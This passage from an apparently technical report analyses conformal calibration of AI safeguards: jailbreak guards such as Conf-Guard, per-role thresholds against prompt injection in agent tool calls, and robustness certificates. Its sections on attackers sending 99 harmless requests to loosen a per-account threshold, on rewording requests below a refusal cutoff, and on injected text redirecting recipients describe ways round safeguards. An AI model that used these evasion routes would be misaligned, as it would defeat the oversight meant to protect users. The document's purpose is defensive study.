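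3. *The losses are bounded, and a safe setting exists.* If no version of an input can lose more than B, neither can the worst one. Likewise, if every version loses at most α at λmax, so does the worst one.

4. *The curves are exchangeable.* Each L̃ᵢ comes from case i alone by the same recipe, so reordering the cases only reorders the curves.

The theorem allows the attacker to know the model, the threshold and the correct answer, because L̃ₙ₊₁(λ̂) accounts for the best response to the deployed threshold. It also allows the attacker to alter every test case, but each case must be a random draw from the honest population before it is altered. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which honest case to alter or writes a request from scratch.

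This protection makes outputs more cautious for honest users whether or not anyone attacks. In the running example, the budget is 99 failures. Suppose that at some threshold 60 images fail unaltered and an attacker could make another 70 fail. The total of 130 is over budget, so λ has to rise. If the total reaches 99 at a threshold where only 45 images fail unaltered, honest users have a loss of about 0.045, less than half of what the operator was willing to accept, and correspondingly more cautious outputs.

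The operator can use a less conservative threshold if attacks reach only a share q of cases, regardless of how vulnerable each case is. It can then calibrate on (1 − q)Lᵢ + qL̃ᵢ, which meets the same conditions. With q = 0.10, a threshold at which 75 images fail unaltered and 200 fail in the worst case gives a total loss of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 200 = 87.5, which is within the budget. This calculation is invalid if attackers target the vulnerable cases.

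### When an attack program misses the worst case

For a modern neural network, nobody can usually compute the supremum exactly. A tempting shortcut is to run an attack program on every calibration image and record the largest loss it finds, Aᵢ(λ). This is a lower estimate, since the program may miss a better attack. The theorem then gives E[Aₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, which limits the harm from that program only. Against the best possible attacker, all that follows is

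E[L̃ₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + E[L̃ₙ₊₁(λ̂) − Aₙ₊₁(λ̂)].

The last term consists of the attacks the program missed, so the operator cannot estimate it from the program's results. If the program finds harmful alterations for 99 of the 999 images but such alterations exist for 160, the calibration appears to meet a target of 0.10 while a better attacker can cause a loss of about 0.16.

The shortcut can also break monotonicity. A separate search at each threshold may fail at a loose threshold but succeed at a stricter one, so the measured loss rises as the threshold gets stricter. To restore monotonicity, one can pool all the altered versions found for an image and, at each threshold, take the largest loss over that pool, but the estimate is still too low.

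Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that stronger attacks have already defeated some popular defences. Researchers therefore look for certified bounds, which hold whatever method the attacker uses. If Uᵢ(λ) is never below L̃ᵢ(λ) and meets the theorem's conditions, calibrating on Uᵢ keeps the worst-case loss at or below α. A loose bound makes the system too cautious but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

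### Three ways to get a certified bound

The simplest bound comes from a network with a known Lipschitz constant, a number C such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most Cr. Suppose the score s(x, y), which measures how badly answer y fits input x, has constant C. An attacker who moves the input by at most r can then raise the true answer's score by at most Cr, so adding Cr to the usual calibrated threshold is enough to keep the true answer in the set. If the usual threshold is 0.80 and Cr is 0.05, the robust threshold is 0.85.

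Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an existing network is intractable in general, and estimates that are easy to compute are very loose. Massena and colleagues therefore train networks whose layers keep the constant at 1. Attention-based networks, including today's language models, do not generally have a finite Lipschitz constant.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a coverage target of 90% and allowed changes of up to 0.02, the method's average prediction set had 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds to compute. An older method based on random noise took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels for every image. However, it used only 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and methods of its generation needed about 10,000 to give reasonably small sets. A set of 111 labels is also too large for most purposes, and the measured coverage of 97.4% exceeded the target because the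 bound is conservative.

Network verification instead tracks how far a change in the input can spread through a particular network, layer by layer. The operator can do this once, during calibration, so test cases need no extra computation. But the method requires access to the network's internals. Massena and colleagues report that the computation required grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and they could not run it on ImageNet.

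Randomised smoothing needs no access to the internals. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. If an attacker moves an image by a distance much smaller than σ, the noisy versions of the original and the altered image have largely the same distribution. A failure that has probability p on the original image can then have probability at most

g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

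on the altered one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a failure rate of 10% can rise to at most 22%.

Earlier methods estimated p separately for each image by running the model on many noisy copies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) applies the bound to the calibration procedure as a whole, so it needs only one random draw of noise for each calibration and test image. The noisy cases are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration to a target α′ keeps the average of p at or below α′. Because g is concave, the average of g(p) is at most g of the average, so the failure rate under attack is at most g(α′). The operator then picks α′ so that g(α′) = α. With the same σ and r, keeping the failure rate under attack to at most 10% requires calibrating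 to 3.7%, or to 1.1% if r doubles to 0.5.

This cut the time for 1,000 ImageNet images with a large vision model on one graphics processor from 71 minutes, using 128 noisy copies, to 33 seconds. The sets were about as large as those from an earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. On CIFAR-10, they were smaller than the sets from verification and Lipschitz-bounded networks at the small distances those methods handle. Part of that advantage may come from the model, since smoothing works with any accurate off-the-shelf classifier.

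The single-draw guarantee is weaker in one respect. Older methods ensure that if the set for the original image contains the right label, so does the set for the altered one. Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee this only on average over the noise, so the same image can get a small set on one run and a large one on the next. The noise also has to be fresh for every query, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee. But with fresh noise, an attacker who can resubmit the same image can keep trying until a draw is favourable.

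In a test of general risk control on street photographs, the system masked every region that might contain a given kind of object, and the loss was the share of the object's pixels left uncovered. The target was 0.15. With r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the formula gives a calibration level of about 0.10. For cars, the measured loss fell from 0.140 to 0.083, and the mask grew from 8.3% of the picture to 11.0%. For pedestrians, who fill 1.6% of the average picture, the mask grew from 18.9% to 25.2%. In both cases, protection from very small changes made the mask about a third larger. The calibration used only 100 images.

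An operator who finds these drawbacks too great can keep the ordinary threshold and measure how far an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues use the certified bounds to count how many images in an evaluation set would keep their true label in the prediction set under any permitted attack. After a statistical correction, this gives a lower limit on coverage that holds for all attack sizes at once, with a chosen probability. The evaluation images must be separate from the calibration images. Massena and colleagues found that two similar guarantees, from 2022 and 2024, were incorrect because they did not account for this requirement.

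### Certificates that may sometimes be wrong

Smoothing can also certify single predictions. The certificate guarantees that no change to the image within distance r can alter its predicted label. The standard procedure takes about 2,000 runs of the model per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, replaces it with a test that takes little compute and is allowed to be wrong at a controlled rate.

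The fast test approves an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy is above λ. An approval is false if the attacker has altered the image and changed its label. Only images that the slow certificate would reject can be falsely approved, so the researchers run that certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and count a loss of 1 whenever the fast test approves one that the certificate rejects. Conformal risk control then sets λ, with the target lowered to allow for the attack as before. This gives a marginal certificate, which means that on average at most a fraction α of all inputs will be false approvals, but any single approval may be wrong.

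With α = 0.05 and r = 0.14 on ImageNet, the single-run test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the multi-run certificate. The system also used 50 runs per image to choose the label. When the researchers ran the multi-run certificate on whatever the single-run test rejected, 72% passed, at an average of 829 runs per image. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, and it stayed below 5% under an attack designed to defeat smoothing.

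At r = 0.5, the low-compute test approved only 29% of images, compared with 55% for the high-compute certificate. The paper gives no result for the low-compute test at r = 0.75. The corrected target at that distance is about 0.0008, but in the formula the unseen case alone adds 0.002 with 500 calibration images, so no threshold below the maximum can pass, which may explain the missing result. A variant calculates the worst case for each calibration image, using up to 20,000 runs per image, and doesn't need the lower target. With a stronger vision model, it approved 39% of images at r = 0.75, compared with 60% for the high-compute certificate.

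The limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. If the test approves 29% of images and 5% of all images are false approvals, about one approval in six is false. That error rate is acceptable when approval only lets an input skip a more demanding check, but not when people treat each approval as proof.

### Why small changes suit images better than language

The distance limit makes some sense for images because a tiny change in brightness doesn't turn a car into a pedestrian. But the distances in these experiments are very small. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, and a distance of 0.25 spread evenly over them changes each by about a sixth of one of the 256 brightness levels. A small sticker might change a ten-by-ten-pixel patch by half the brightness range, which is a distance of 8.7.

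Text has no comparable limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, which may change the correct answer. A paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A limit small enough to preserve the meaning excludes most of the rewordings an attacker would try, and one large enough to include them also allows sentences that mean something else. With the larger limit, the supremum would be close to B for almost every case, and the system would stay at λmax.

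The November 2026 paper also tested a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The certificate that takes more computation covered 89% of items against one inserted token (a word or part of a word) but only 15% against five. The test that takes less computation approved 71% of items with one insertion and 4.5% with five. Because 4.5% is below the 5% limit on false approvals, the test would meet the limit at five insertions even if every approval were false. The measured rate of false approvals was 3.3%.

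A more basic problem is that Proposition 7 usually doesn't cover jailbreaks. It protects honest cases that somebody has altered, such as a document with a few planted words. A person who asks a language model for help with a crime usually hasn't altered an honest request, so there is no honest original around which to set a limit.

### Calibrating on real attacks

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) therefore calibrate on malicious conversations. Their guard computes a score after every turn of a conversation between a user and a language model, and a low score suggests a jailbreak. When the score falls to λ or below, the guard withholds the latest answer and ends the conversation, so a larger λ makes the guard more cautious.

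Suppose the scores in a malicious user's conversation are 4.1, 2.6 and 0.9, and the third answer is the first unsafe one. Any λ of at least 0.9 stops this conversation in time. A λ of 3 would stop it a turn earlier, but it would also end an honest user's conversation whose scores are 3.8, 2.2 and 3.5.

Let mᵢ be the lowest score in conversation i up to and including the first unsafe answer. The loss is 1 if λ is below mᵢ, because the user then sees that answer, and 0 otherwise. If the model never gives an unsafe answer, the loss is 0 at every λ. The loss never increases with λ, and an infinitely large λ stops every conversation at the start, so the ordinary theorem applies. With 416 calibration conversations and α = 0.10, λ̂ is the 376th smallest mᵢ, and at most 40 of the calibration attacks produce an unsafe answer that the user sees. If the next malicious conversation is exchangeable with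 these, the user sees no unsafe answer with probability at least 90%.

This probability includes attacks that the model refuses by itself, so it isn't the share of attacks that the guard stops. It covers only malicious conversations. If 90% of all conversations had to end safely, a service with few attackers could meet the target without stopping any of them.

A second version of the guard checks the user's message before the model answers, which saves the computation needed to generate the answer. It is meant to stop the conversation at the first malicious message.

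### How many honest conversations does the guard end?

The theorem doesn't limit false refusals, which depend on how well the score separates honest from malicious conversations. Zhang and colleagues combined existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how far each turn lies from its five nearest neighbours in a set of benign turns. With one small classifier and a 5% false refusal rate, the combination reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 31%.

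In most of the test conversations, one language model attacked another, either GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another set, people wrote the attack messages and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. Each set had two versions, one in which the target model behaved normally and one in which it was instructed to comply on the last turn. For each set, the table shows results for the best version of the guard when it wrongly ended about 5% of benign conversations.

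| Source of the attacks | Target model | Guaranteed share of attacks that fail | Attacks that succeeded in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | normal | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | told to comply | 97.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | normal | 73.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | told to comply | 85.5% | 12.5% |
| People | normal | 57.5% | 19.8% |
| People | told to comply | 44.5% | 47.2% |

Some versions of the guard combine several scores conservatively, so the guaranteed share can be well below the measured one. The human attacks were much harder to separate from honest use. When the target had instructions to comply, nearly half of these attacks succeeded, and 19% still did when the guard ended 15% of benign conversations. These figures are imprecise because each human set had fewer than 90 benign test conversations, so a rate of 5% is about four conversations.

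Wrongly ending 5% of honest conversations is a lot for a large service. If 1% of 100,000 conversations are malicious, the guard wrongly ends about 4,950 honest conversations to stop at most 1,000 attacks. Long honest conversations are especially likely to be ended, since one low score at any turn is enough.

Calibration requires few attacks. The guarantee held in tests with as few as 15 malicious conversations, and results with 60 were close to those with 416. With a 95% target, though, 15 conversations give a negative risk budget, so the guard ends every conversation immediately.

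### Which guard did the calibration attackers face?

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can change tactics within a conversation without violating exchangeability, because only whole conversations need to be exchangeable, not the turns within them. The conversations are exchangeable if a developer draws attackers at random from one pool and each does her best to break the model. The researchers suggest hiring randomly selected red teams (people paid to attack a system to test it).

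The argument is correct for attacks from the hired testers, but different people will attack the deployed system. The testers may be more skilled than most of these attackers and less persistent than a few. If a fifth of later attacks come from a new population that always succeeds, a guard calibrated to α = 0.10 can let through 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 28% of attacks.

In one test of new tactics, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others. The guarantee held for most versions of the guard but failed for some. The attacker was the same language model throughout, so the test changed the tactics but not the population.

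It also matters whether the calibration attackers knew about the guard. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the automated attackers appear to have faced only the target model, without Conf-Guard. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated attacker attacking the guards, but its published instructions cover only the target model and the conversation so far, and they tested every guard on the same fixed sets of conversations. The human attacks were even further removed from the guard, because Zhang and colleagues replayed existing messages, which could not be adapted to the new model's answers.

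The attackers in the calibration set had not faced the guard. This doesn't matter for an attacker who has never heard of the guard, because it does nothing visible until it ends the conversation, and everything before that happens as it would have without it. But an attacker who knows about the guard, or who starts again after it ends a conversation, can write differently from the first message. Those conversations are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The experiments could not detect the difference, because the test attackers had not faced the guard either.

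The operator could hire new attackers to test a guard with a provisional threshold. Their conversations would show what happens at that threshold and, if the attackers behaved the same way, at stricter thresholds, which end conversations sooner. They would not show what happens at looser thresholds, because the guard would have ended some conversations too soon. If the operator then changed the threshold, later attackers would face a guard the hired ones never saw, and might behave differently.

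It would also help to treat each attacker, rather than each conversation, as one case. The loss would be 1 if any of the attacker's conversations succeeded within, say, a week. Attackers could then learn from earlier failures without violating exchangeability, as long as the hired attackers had the same time and number of accounts as real ones. The calibration would be more expensive, since an attacker's whole week would count as a single case.

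### Who bears the cost of each approach?

Worst-case calibration makes a strong assumption about how much an attacker can change the input, but assumes almost nothing about how the attacker behaves. It suits a camera or scanner whose images somebody might tamper with slightly. It gives every honest user larger prediction sets or wider masks, even if nobody ever attacks.

Conf-Guard puts no limit on what attackers write, which makes it far more suitable for language, but it assumes that future attackers will behave like the ones in the calibration set. It also ends some honest users' conversations, and a stricter guarantee makes it end more conversations. Most other honest users notice nothing.

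An operator that doubts its attackers will stay the same could guarantee the false refusal rate instead. It would take 999 honest conversations and choose the most cautious λ that ends no more than 49 of them. The next honest conversation would then have at most a 5% chance of ending early, even if attackers changed tactics, because honest users' conversations don't depend on what attackers do. The operator could still measure how many known attacks the guard stops at that setting, but it would have no guarantee about new ones.

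## Do separate thresholds for users or actions help?

Colluders can harm other people because everyone shares one risk budget. An operator could instead give each user, or each kind of action, its own threshold and budget. Losses under one threshold would then not affect the others, but each threshold would need its own calibration data.

### One threshold per user

In their 2026 paper, De Toni and colleagues propose calibrating the recommender separately on each user's history. If user u has m calibration cases with loss curves L₁(λ), …, Lₘ(λ), that user's threshold is

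λ̂ᵤ = inf{ λ : (L₁(λ) + … + Lₘ(λ) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α }.

This is the ordinary rule with B = 1, except that the sum includes only one user's losses. Colluders who flag a tenth of their videos get a strict filter on their own feeds, and other users' thresholds don't change.

The researchers tested personal thresholds against their strongest attack on the KuaiRand data, with 1% of users colluding. They raised honest users' nDCG by 0.3 and recall by 0.4 compared with a global threshold under the same attack, and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. The filter removed or replaced only about 1.5 videos per list. Both systems met their risk targets.

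Isolating users from colluders probably accounts for only part of this gain. Most people flag very little, so a personal threshold would give them a looser filter even if nobody colluded. The advantage grew with the strength of the attack, which suggests that isolation matters too, but separating the two effects would require a comparison without colluders. Personal thresholds also don't stop colluders from influencing a scoring model that the platform retrains on everyone's flags.

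The published formula doesn't make clear what counts as a case. It divides by the number of a user's held-out interactions, but every term in its sum is the loss of the same recommended list. One list gives only one loss, however many videos the user has watched, so the theorem applies only if the operator has many separate lists for each user.

Those lists must also be exchangeable with the user's next one. An operator setting a shared threshold can draw calibration users at random and hope that the next user is another random draw. But a personal threshold is calibrated on the user's past lists, so the next list always comes after them, and the user's tastes may have changed by then. For example, someone who has just stopped drinking may no longer want cocktail videos, but their history contains no flags on such videos.

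### How much data does each threshold need?

With B = 1, the system stays at λmax unless the user has at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for a target of 0.05 and 99 for a target of 0.01. With exactly 99 cases and a target of 0.01, the budget is zero, so the threshold must reduce the loss to zero on every one of those cases.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that no other deterministic rule can work with less data of the same kind. Suppose a rule picks a threshold below λmax after m cases without any loss. Now shuffle m curves that are always zero with one curve that has loss B at that threshold. With probability 1/(m + 1), the bad curve is the test case and the rule is given only the zero curves. The expected loss is therefore at least B/(m + 1), which exceeds α if m + 1 is less than B/α. With so few cases, the rule must return λmax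 even if none of them had any loss. The result does not exclude methods that also use other people's data.

Beyond the minimum, extra data helps in steps. If each loss is 0 or 1 and the target is 0.01, the rule allows no failures for a user with 99 to 198 cases and allows the first failure at 199.

Recommenders need especially long histories because their targets are low. In the earlier example, the operator wanted people to flag at most 0.15% of the videos in their lists. A personal threshold for that target requires at least 666 lists from one person, or 13,320 videos at 20 per list. Capping each loss at 0.05, as before, would reduce the minimum to 33 lists.

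Setting new users to λmax is safe but useless here, because they have no watched videos for the system to repeat. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting them with a preset risk tolerance, or with that of their friends or of people who behave similarly, and refining it as feedback arrives. None of these starting points comes with a guarantee for the new user. Borrowing from friends or similar users could also let colluders regain influence, since a group could befriend new users or imitate their behaviour.

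People who never flag anything have the opposite problem, because a personal threshold switches their filter off once their history is long enough, even if they dislike what they see. Personal thresholds remove the colluders' influence, but they also remove the protection that other people's flags provide under a shared threshold.

### When good behaviour earns a looser threshold

Personal thresholds suit cases where the person who reports a loss also bears it. A viewer who lies about disliking videos mainly makes their own feed worse. The following argument about harm to other people is this report's own.

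Suppose a language-model service sets a separate threshold for each account and counts a loss of 1 for every harmful answer. The target is 0.01. An attacker sends 99 harmless requests, which a script can do in minutes. The account's total loss is zero, so the rule sets the loosest threshold, and the attacker then makes the harmful request. The attacker can put the harmful request last every time, whereas it would come last only 1% of the time if the hundred requests were in random order.

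A shared threshold is much harder to loosen in this way because the attacker supplies only part of the calibration set, whereas they supply all of it for a personal threshold. If the attacker's 99 harmless requests were part of a shared calibration set of 999, the bound on honest users' expected loss would rise only from 0.0100 to 0.0111.

An operator can keep some of the benefit of personal thresholds by deploying whichever is stricter, the personal or the shared threshold. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the shared guarantee still holds. A bad record can tighten an account's threshold, but a good record can't loosen it beyond the shared one. However, attackers can abandon an account with a bad record, and people who over-report into the shared calibration set can still make the system stricter for everybody.

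### Separate thresholds within one action

Operators can also set thresholds for the parts of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents, which act by sending structured commands called tool calls. In a command to send an email, text from a web page may legitimately shape the body field, but it should never determine the recipient field. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in such text, for example to redirect a payment to another account.

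Each field has a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. The loss is 1 if untrusted text changed the field against the user's wishes and the system let it through. A detector scores how much more the field resembles the untrusted text than the user's instructions. The field passes if its score is at most τ, so here a lower threshold is more cautious. The system calibrates a separate τ for each role. When it blocks a field, it restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abandons the action or refers it to a person.

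One threshold for all fields can hide failures in a rare role. Suppose recipients make up a share p = 0.02 of all fields, and the operator limits the overall violation rate to α = 0.05. Among 1,000 fields, 20 are recipients and the operator tolerates 50 violations, so attackers could change all 20 recipients without exceeding the limit. In general, the violation rate for a role can reach α/p, or 100% if that is lower.

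To limit violations among recipients to 5%, an operator who sees only the overall rate must aim for an overall rate of αp = 0.001. Rahman and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same detector scores and total losses, where the violations are all in message bodies in the first and all in recipient fields in the second. A rule that uses only scores and totals cannot distinguish the two, so it has to be strict enough for the second. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem with groups of questions, where a global threshold can meet its target overall while failing a minority group.

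Separate thresholds save hardly any data in this example. A shared target of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration fields. A separate target of 0.05 for recipients needs only 19 recipients, but collecting them takes about 950 fields on average. The advantage of separate thresholds is that the operator can be stricter with recipients than with message bodies.

The experiments replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On InjecAgent, a conformal rule with one threshold and an overall target of 10% kept total violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. The table compares defences across the six models. One defence is a fixed threshold modelled on PACT, an existing defence that traces the source of each argument.

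| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed when it restores trusted values | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

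Role thresholds stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields. Small samples may explain some of this interference. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields per model. With 145 fields and a target of 1%, the rule allows no violations.

Most of the protection against new attacks came from setting separate thresholds for each role rather than from conformal calibration. When the researchers changed the attacks or the models but kept the old thresholds, fixed and conformal role thresholds both met a 2% target in all eight conditions. A single conformal threshold met it only 57.5% of the time. Conformal calibration helped more when the researchers recalibrated on the new conditions. It then met the target 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for fixed role thresholds.

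Rare roles remain a problem. Each calibration set contained at most 22 credential fields, and some contained none. The lowest risk target the rule could support for credentials averaged 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credential fields with target and command fields. The attackers caused no violations in credential fields in the tests, but the guarantee covers only the pool's average, so credentials could still have a higher failure rate than the pool.

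The guarantee also depends on how common attacks are, because it limits violations as a share of all fields with a given role, attacked or not. In the tests, 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked. If attackers reached only 1% of target fields in practice, the system would meet a 1% target even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating only on attacks, as Conf-Guard does, avoids this dependence.

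### What can an operator promise to groups?

The operator can define groups by role or by individual user before looking at the calibration losses. Aldirawi and Guo prove that running the ordinary rule separately within each such group keeps that group's expected loss at or below its target. The original proof applies within each group because its cases are still exchangeable with one another once we know which cases belong to it. If a case belongs to several groups, the operator can use the strictest of their thresholds.

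For prediction sets, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a less cautious way to handle overlapping groups. They fit a threshold that depends on all the group memberships at once. Coverage in each group G is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group that makes up 10% of the population, coverage exceeds the target by at most one percentage point. With 999 cases, the excess could be ten points, so with a 90% target the bound no longer rules out sets that always contain the answer. A randomised version meets the target exactly.

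Group guarantees also protect against some attacks on the test cases. If the expected loss is at most α in every group, it is at most α for any mix of the groups, so an attacker can't push it above α just by sending more cases from one group. A separate threshold for tax questions could have handled the rush of them at the router between two language models, without anyone knowing how many would arrive. But an attacker who picks the worst cases within a group can still raise the expected loss above α.

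Methods that estimate the risk at every input also become less reliable for rare groups. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues bound a group's excess risk by the method's estimation error times a factor that grows as the group shrinks. For root mean square error, the factor is ten for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

### Why can't every input have its own guarantee?

It would be natural to keep dividing the groups until each input had its own. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this fails for continuous inputs, where no exact input ever repeats. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input whatever the distribution of the data, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues has a short proof:

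1. Pick any input x and any answer y, however absurd. Imagine a second world that matches the real one except that one case in ten million is exactly (x, y).

2. In the second world, x always comes with the answer y, because no other case has exactly this input. The method must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.

3. With 999 calibration cases, the chance that any of them is the planted case is below 0.0001. The method almost always sees data that could have come from either world, so it must also include y almost 90% of the time in the real one. Making the planted case ever rarer removes the "almost".

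4. The answer y was arbitrary, so every possible answer has at least a 90% chance of being in the set.

A method that ignores the data could do as well by returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise. The result applies to every distribution with continuous inputs. It doesn't apply to personal thresholds because the same user can return hundreds of times.

A weaker guarantee would hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. The operator can provide it by running ordinary conformal prediction with a target error rate of αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, that means 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The operator has to be as conservative here as the one who saw only the overall violation rate, since neither knows in advance which group will suffer the losses.

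Choosing a family of groups in advance helps only if the family is simple enough. For example, the operator could represent each input as a point in a space and protect every large enough group that a flat boundary separates from the rest. With 999 cases, this family is too complex if the space has 1,999 or more dimensions. An attacker who selects vulnerable questions after seeing the system's answers can create a group outside any family simple enough to work.

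### Users who choose or disguise their group

A looser threshold for one group gives outsiders a reason to join that group. Suppose a drug-information service is less cautious with people who say they are doctors. If 1,000 real doctors have an average loss of 0.01 and 100 impostors have an average loss of 0.50, the average for everyone who claims to be a doctor is about 0.055. The guarantee still holds for the real doctors, but the service cannot tell which users they are.

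Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, study people, such as credit applicants, who alter their inputs to influence a prediction. The operator lists the alterations it expects and calibrates on the worst score each person could produce with them. The group version does this separately for each group and guarantees coverage within each one, based on the group a person belonged to before any alteration.

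As stated, that theorem fails if people can change their apparent group. Suppose a lender's threshold is 0.9 for self-employed applicants and 0.3 for salaried ones, where a higher threshold gives a larger prediction set. The 0.9 threshold covers a self-employed applicant whose true outcome has a score of 0.8. If she poses as salaried and the score stays at 0.8, the system applies the 0.3 threshold and excludes the true outcome. The proof works only if people's alterations leave their group unchanged or the operator knows their original group.

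One repair, again this report's own, is to give each apparent group the strictest threshold among all the groups whose members could pass for it. Nobody then gets a looser threshold than their true group requires, so the guarantee for each true group holds. But if anyone can pass for anyone, every group gets the strictest threshold, and honest members of easier groups face a stricter one than they need. Separate thresholds are therefore useful only where the operator can verify membership or make it hard to fake. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses fractional membership to offer guarantees for groups that the operator cannot observe directly, but the fractions would have to remain accurate when people try to disguise themselves.

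The roles of fields in a tool call are harder to fake than claims about a user, because the tool's designer decides which field is the recipient. An attacker can still try to move the harm elsewhere, for example by getting the agent to write a password in the body of a message, where the rules are looser. Rahman and colleagues' guarantee does not cover leaks through low-risk fields, the agent's choice of tool, or the order of its calls.

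## What happens when users adapt to the threshold?

Users may pose as doctors to get a looser threshold, and even if everyone faces the same threshold, they can change what they send until it passes. When they do, the operator's calibration data is out of date, because it was collected before the deployed threshold prompted the change.

Let D(λ) be the distribution of cases while threshold λ is in use. Performative shift is the change in this distribution when the operator deploys a different threshold. The next user comes from D(λ̂), while the calibration cases come from whatever distribution the previous threshold produced, so they are not exchangeable. The risk that matters is

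R(λ) = E[L(λ)], where the case comes from D(λ).

The name comes from performative prediction, a theory that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict.

### How a stricter threshold can raise the risk

Suppose a language-model service gives every request a risk score from 0 to 1 and answers requests that score below a cutoff t. Let λ = 1 − t, so that a higher λ means a lower, more cautious cutoff. Harmful requests have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answering one counts as a loss of 1.

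At a cutoff of t = 0.20, 20% of harmful requests pass, and nobody disguises them. The operator tightens the cutoff to 0.15. Somebody responds to the extra refusals by publishing a guide to rewording requests, which lowers any score by 0.10. Every request with an original score below 0.25 then passes, so the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

The stricter cutoff did not raise the loss on any fixed request. On the old requests, it would have cut the loss by 0.05, but the change in the requests added 0.10, so the loss rose by 0.05 overall. The original proof compares the loss of one test case at two thresholds, but here changing the threshold also changes the test case.

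The proof would work again if the value of each user's loss curve at λ were the loss after the user had reacted to λ. These curves would have to be exchangeable and never rise as λ increases. But the operator sees each user's reaction only at the threshold in use, so must make assumptions about the rest of the curve.

### The moving cutoff

Now suppose rewording can lower a score by at most 0.05, whatever the cutoff. With α = 0.10, calibration on the original requests gives a cutoff of t = 0.10 (ignoring the small term for the unseen case). Users whose requests score between 0.10 and 0.15 reword them to score just below 0.10, and 15% of harmful requests pass.

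The operator notices and recalibrates on the logged scores. Of these, 10% are spread evenly below 0.10, another 5% cluster just under the current cutoff, and none lie between 0.10 and 0.15. The loosest cutoff with at most 10% of scores below it is just under the cluster. But moving the cutoff there barely helps, because the same users lower their scores slightly further.

| Cutoff in use | Harmful requests that pass | Next cutoff, based on logged scores |
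|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 15% | just below 0.100 |
| 0.075 | 12.5% | just below 0.075 |
| 0.050 | 10% | 0.100 |

If users aim 0.001 below the cutoff each time, the operator needs about fifty rounds to lower it to roughly 0.05, where the target is met. The next recalibration then raises the cutoff back to 0.10. Everyone who scored between 0.05 and 0.10 has moved below 0.05, so the log contains no requests in that range, and raising the cutoff appears to add no risk.

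An operator who knows that users can lower their scores by 0.05 can subtract that amount from every original score before calibrating. This gives t = 0.05 at once, and 10% of harmful requests pass. If users could lower their scores by 0.10 or more, the operator would have to refuse everything.

This harms benign users near the cutoff. If 4% of benign requests score between 0.05 and 0.10, the service now refuses them unless their senders also learn to reword. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, uses the term "social burden" for the average effort that deserving people must make to be accepted.

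### Do real users respond this precisely?

The standard model of strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives each user a benefit u from acceptance and a cost c(x, x′) of changing features x into x′. A user changes features only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and c(x, x′) is less than u. Such a user changes no more than necessary and so stops at the boundary. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), where the system may also decline to decide, users who manipulate likewise move their feature exactly to the threshold.

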